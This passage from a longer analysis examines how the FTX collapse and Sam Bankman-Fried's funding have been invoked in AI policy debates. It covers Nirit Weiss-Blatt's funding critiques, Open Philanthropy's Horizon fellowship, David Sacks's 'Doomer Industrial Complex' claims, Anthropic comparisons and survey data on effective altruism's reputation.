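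Neither inquiry settled whether the leaders should have foreseen trouble. TIME reported in March 2023 that people had repeatedly warned them about Bankman-Fried years before FTX failed. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a forum post from July 2024, lists places where the leaders' accounts seem to conflict with press reports. One is whether they knew of allegations of unethical behaviour after an early dispute at Alameda. Another is whether a group of them on Slack ignored a warning, four months before the collapse, that he was under criminal investigation. According to the post, he had also served on CEA's board, worked there briefly and been one of its largest donors before he founded Alameda. The leaders had known him for years, so they had less excuse than outside investors for misjudging him.

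Weiss-Blatt's article mentions none of this, though it would have given her a better argument than her one about earning to give. Leaders who hear that a major donor is untrustworthy and keep working with him have shown poor judgement, even if they never suspected a crime.

### Whether the warnings about AI lose their force

Weiss-Blatt can blame Bankman-Fried's money at most for helping the AI safety movement grow. By her own account, effective altruism's core cared about existential risk by 2012, and he didn't start his fund until 2022. Gleiberman traces the concern back further. By 2004 Toby Ord was working with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk, and in a 2007 forum post Carl Shulman, another influential figure, set out an agenda much like today's longtermism.

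His crime also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. That depends on what AI systems can do, what goals they end up with and how well people can control them, none of which would be different if FTX had been honest.

Weiss-Blatt could reply that the public can't check those things. Most people will never read the technical research, so they have to judge a warning partly by who gives it. This is a good reply, and it makes the movement's honesty and judgement relevant after all. Days after the collapse, Cowen made the related point that people who specialised in foreseeing catastrophes had missed the one about to destroy their own fund.

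However, learning that a warning about AI is unreliable gives you no reason to think that AI is safe. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and then a group warns you that it is. If the group would give that warning nine times in ten when the danger was real and one time in ten when it wasn't, you should raise your estimate to 50 percent. If you later learn that the group would have warned you just as often either way, you should return to your original 10 percent, but no lower.

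The forum posts also complicate Weiss-Blatt's argument. They show people who worried about AI in private advising each other to say less about it in public, because it sounded strange and put recruits off. This gives readers reason to doubt how frank these people were with newcomers. But if they had made up the danger for gain, they would hardly have spent years treating it as an embarrassment.

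## How has the FTX episode been used in AI policy debates, and with what effect?

Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to report who funds warnings about AI. In her Freethink essay, she suggests three questions for any story that raises fears of out-of-control AI: who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for their work. She asks reporters to tell readers which network a quoted effective altruist belongs to, not to denounce every one they quote. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbies for strict rules, for example, she thinks the story should mention the huge cryptocurrency gift it received.

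*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), shows what this kind of checking can add. In September 2026 a programmer named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI labs were gambling with human survival. At first Goertzel more or less believed the story of an insider alarmed by his own work. After looking into Coxon's background, he concluded that Coxon had held these fears before joining the labs, and that an effective altruist network had helped him publicise his exit. But Goertzel also thought Coxon was sincere and technically strong.

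Asking who funds AI safety research has its limits. Donors often fund people who already agree with them, so a grant may explain how a warning reached the newspapers but not why anyone believed it. In the summer of 2022, a reporter who asked could easily have found out that Bankman-Fried was funding AI safety research, but not that FTX was misusing its customers' deposits.

Weiss-Blatt described the essay as a small part of an upcoming book. In April 2026, her Techdirt biography still listed only her earlier book, on the backlash against technology companies.

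### The money behind the laws

On Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt connects effective altruist money to four policies: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Rishi Sunak's AI agenda as British prime minister, the European Union's AI Act, and California's SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with strict liability provisions for AI developers. In her account, extreme warnings frighten politicians into strict rules they later regret. She quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, as saying that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high".

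Very little of the money in these stories came from FTX. The Future Fund shut down in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before most of these policy fights began in earnest. Weiss-Blatt credits Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, with getting general-purpose AI systems into the EU's AI Act, and the institute's fortune came from Vitalik Buterin.

In Washington, the money for AI policy work came from Open Philanthropy. A 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service's first group of technology fellows. Horizon placed fellows in federal agencies, think tanks and congressional offices, including those of three senators leading work on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million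 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The article mentions Bankman-Fried only to explain what effective altruism is.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and Horizon said that it didn't pursue particular policies or screen people for their views on AI risk. However, Politico found an August 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. The fellowship was a much more direct route to lawmakers than anything FTX is known to have paid for, though none of this shows that the fellows changed a bill.

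Weiss-Blatt seems to have missed the strongest link between FTX and legislation, which is the $6.5 million FTX gave the Center for AI Safety in 2022. She writes that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, worked with Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, to pass the bill. Politico puts Open Philanthropy's grant to the center in late 2022 at $5.2 million, which would make FTX the larger donor of the two that year. Yet in December 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds, perhaps because she relied on public grant lists, which leave out the FTX money. Even this link is weak, because the FTX grant came two years before the fight over the bill.

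### Pinker, Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker used Weiss-Blatt's half-billion-dollar total to attack effective altruism's priorities. In November 2023 he wrote that he had been a fan of the movement until it "became cultish", and that the money spent on AI risk could have saved 100,000 lives if it had gone to fighting malaria, which works out at $5,000 per life.

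Pinker's calculation is a fair way to show what the donors gave up, but it proves that they chose badly only if the AI work did almost no good, which the two sides dispute. The comparison is also strange for FTX's share. At Pinker's price, $30 million would save 6,000 lives, but to the extent that the money came from customers' accounts, Bankman-Fried had no right to spend it on malaria either.

The best-known use of Weiss-Blatt's research came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. In November 2025 he cited her work in a post on X arguing that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that Sacks blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose backers included Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent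 of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

This goes further than Weiss-Blatt's research, which is mostly about who funds organisations. A list of grants can't show why millions of people distrust AI. The poll doesn't help much, since China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, as well as in how much effective altruists spend there.

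An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known blog about effective altruism, said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also said the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than the top-down one Weiss-Blatt describes. He has a point, because hundreds of groups can share a donor without taking orders from it, but groups that depend on one donor may still avoid views that would lose them their next grant.

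Detailed replies to Weiss-Blatt are hard to find. A LessWrong post, *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, dismisses Sacks's talk of an "industrial complex" as a hallucination, but it criticizes him rather than her. Weiss-Blatt reported in a footnote that Stop AI, a small protest group, answered her by posting an obscenity about both her and the Center for AI Safety.

The research on public opinion mostly supports Adelstein. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who want AI safety advocates to communicate differently, so they have a reason to find fault with the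 old approach. Still, if donors had created the public's distrust by paying for extinction warnings, those warnings should have been more effective.

The timing also doesn't fit Sacks's argument. For about a decade, the donors mainly tried to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and they only recently began using online video to reach ordinary people. FLI has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got 1.6 million views from one paid YouTube collaboration.

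Weiss-Blatt was mentioning Bankman-Fried less while Sacks was bringing him back into the debate. In a December 2025 Techdirt article, she gave Moskovitz and Tallinn, but not Bankman-Fried, as examples of the billionaires behind AI risk groups. Her April 2026 review of the documentary *The AI Doc* doesn't mention FTX. She still raises the issue of funding, pointing out that Tristan Harris, one of the film's central figures, runs an organisation that received $500,000 from FLI.

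### Who pays on the other side

By April 2026 Sacks had left his White House job and started his own AI super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Other super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump, were calling AI safety advocates "doomers" and accusing them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. *Most Americans Distrust Crypto, AI Ahead of PAC-Heavy Midterms* put spending by crypto and AI-aligned committees on the 2026 elections in the tens of millions of dollars.

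These campaigns seem to have made little use of Bankman-Fried's name. The Inquirer describes attacks about "doomers" and Anthropic, and the early Anthropic investors it names are Moskovitz and Tallinn. Commentators have used Bankman-Fried's name far more than the super PACs appear to have.

Weiss-Blatt's question about who pays is awkward for the safety side. Leading the Future, the largest target of safety advocates' complaints about industry money, publishes all its donors. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors it doesn't name. But the super PACs on the safety side get money through a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, so voters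 know less about who is behind them, whereas even the FTX Future Fund published many of its grants.

Weiss-Blatt's own work doesn't fully pass the test either. In May 2024 the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, published *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which she wrote with two policy analysts. The paper includes a table showing who founded and funded the two groups behind the 2023 open letters on AI risk. Its first page gives the authors' jobs, including Barkley's as the institute's director of public policy, but not who funds the institute. Readers might want to know, because the institute tries to influence policy too. In March 2025 two of its staff sent the government advice on its AI Action Plan (Chilson and Smith, 2025, *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*).

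Opponents of strict AI rules also have donors who fund think tanks whose staff go into government. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) describes the career of Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI plan as a White House adviser. He was earlier a fellow at the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, and he later joined another think tank with Koch-backed support. Politico found a very similar pattern at Horizon. Anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy's money discredits a Horizon fellow should be equally suspicious of Ball. In both cases, it would be more sensible to disclose the money and then look at the arguments.

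### Anthropic's "FTX energy"

In 2026 critics used Bankman-Fried mainly against Anthropic. In March Elon Musk endorsed a thread on X by a commentator called Lukas, who wrote that the company had "FTX energy". Lukas pointed to its links with effective altruism, its "genius nerd" founders and its habit of presenting itself as the responsible company in its industry. U.Today's *Musk Believes Anthropic Has SBF Vibes* (2026) noted that Musk owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

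The conservative writer David Strom took the comparison further that September in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026). He is right that the money mattered. When Bankman-Fried invested, Anthropic had about 40 people and hadn't released its chatbot, Claude, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese business article. The same article says that Tallinn led the previous funding round and that Moskovitz joined it. So all three men on Weiss-Blatt's list were early investors in Anthropic, and the list fits the company's history better than that of the groups campaigning to restrict AI.

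Calling Bankman-Fried a "spiritual" godfather is harder to justify. On the same day as Strom's article, Émile Torres, a left-wing critic of effective altruism, wrote in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the very first effective altruists. If that is right, Amodei didn't need Bankman-Fried to introduce him to the movement's ideas.

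The comparison also leaves out the fraud, which is why people remember FTX. A similar philosophy and public image are not evidence that Anthropic has committed fraud. But FTX's customers had trusted Bankman-Fried's good intentions, so the similarities do give people a reason to want more than Anthropic's word that it is responsible.

In mid-November 2026, with the company about to go public, Huxiu estimated that the Anthropic stake FTX's bankruptcy estate had sold for about $1.34 billion would have been worth more than $30 billion at the proposed price.

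### Effective altruism's new money

Anthropic's success has helped effective altruism recover from FTX. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, which summarises a Financial Times article, says that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The head of Giving What We Can said that FTX had hurt his organisation but that it had "more than recovered".

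Analysts cited by Gizmodo expect Anthropic's listing to add $15 billion a year to charitable giving. That is more than nine times the $1.6 billion that Weiss-Blatt counts in AI risk funding over about a decade, although much of the new money may go to other causes. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) estimates that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could free well over $100 billion for philanthropy, and predicts that a few grant-makers close to effective altruism will direct a lot of it. These forecasts depend on share prices and on people keeping their promises.

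Critics who don't share Weiss-Blatt's politics also worry about the new money. Torres considers the movement harmful and thinks the listing will make it much richer. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, published in Fortune, Scharpf (2026) told effective altruists that they hadn't invented cost-effective philanthropy. The magazine illustrated her article with a picture of Bankman-Fried.

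Weiss-Blatt's question about who funds AI safety also matters more with the new donors than it did with FTX. Bankman-Fried's fortune came mostly from crypto, so he didn't depend on AI companies doing well. Some of the new donors will own shares in Anthropic while funding groups that judge how dangerous its products are. That could make those groups gentler on the company, a different problem from the exaggerated fear Weiss-Blatt describes. But Pirate Wires reports that over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 asking the White House to slow their companies down, so at least some of them are willing to speak against their financial interests.

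### What surveys show

The collapse hurt effective altruism's reputation among its own members. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed them in December 2022. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that about half said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's leaders and central organisations. *EA Survey 2022* reports that members rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.26 out of 10 in 2020, and that those who answered after the collapse rated it at 6.95.

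The small drop may understate members' dissatisfaction, because people who are very unhappy with a movement tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys. Comparing the same people's scores shows the change more clearly. Of 951 members who gave scores for both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score afterwards and only 4 percent gave a higher one, according to a comment under the forum post *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*.

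A year later, members' satisfaction had fallen further, to 6.77, according to *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024). In the same Rethink Priorities survey, 46 percent of members wanted the community to change more than it already had in response to FTX, and 41 percent thought it had a leadership vacuum. Other controversies during 2023 may have contributed to the decline in satisfaction.

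Most of the public barely noticed, because most people had never heard of effective altruism. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey asked roughly 5,600 American adults which names they recognised. Twenty percent had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16 percent of FTX. Only 1 to 2 percent really knew what effective altruism was. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reported about the same share from polling in 2022 and 2023.

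Among the few who did know the movement, its average rating was 4.4 from those who had also heard of FTX and 5.6 from the rest. FTX may have caused some of this gap, but people who follow financial scandals probably differ from others in many ways. The comparison also covers only about 56 people, one percent of the sample.

There is even less evidence on whether FTX changed what people think about AI. Rethink Priorities asked the same Americans about AI and reported the answers separately, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the answers from those who had heard of FTX and those who hadn't. Any effect on the general public must be small, since people can't hold FTX against AI safety unless they know the two are connected. People who reject warnings about AI often have other reasons. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, some respondents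 objected that wars and pandemics were worse threats.

Politicians and their staff are much more likely than the public to know who funds whom. The 2023 forum post calls it plausible that FTX had unusually alarmed people who work in policy, as some had claimed, but it had no survey data to check this. The public may also know more about FTX now than it did in early 2025. According to *The Altruists* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, a Netflix series of that name has brought the fraud to a wider audience.
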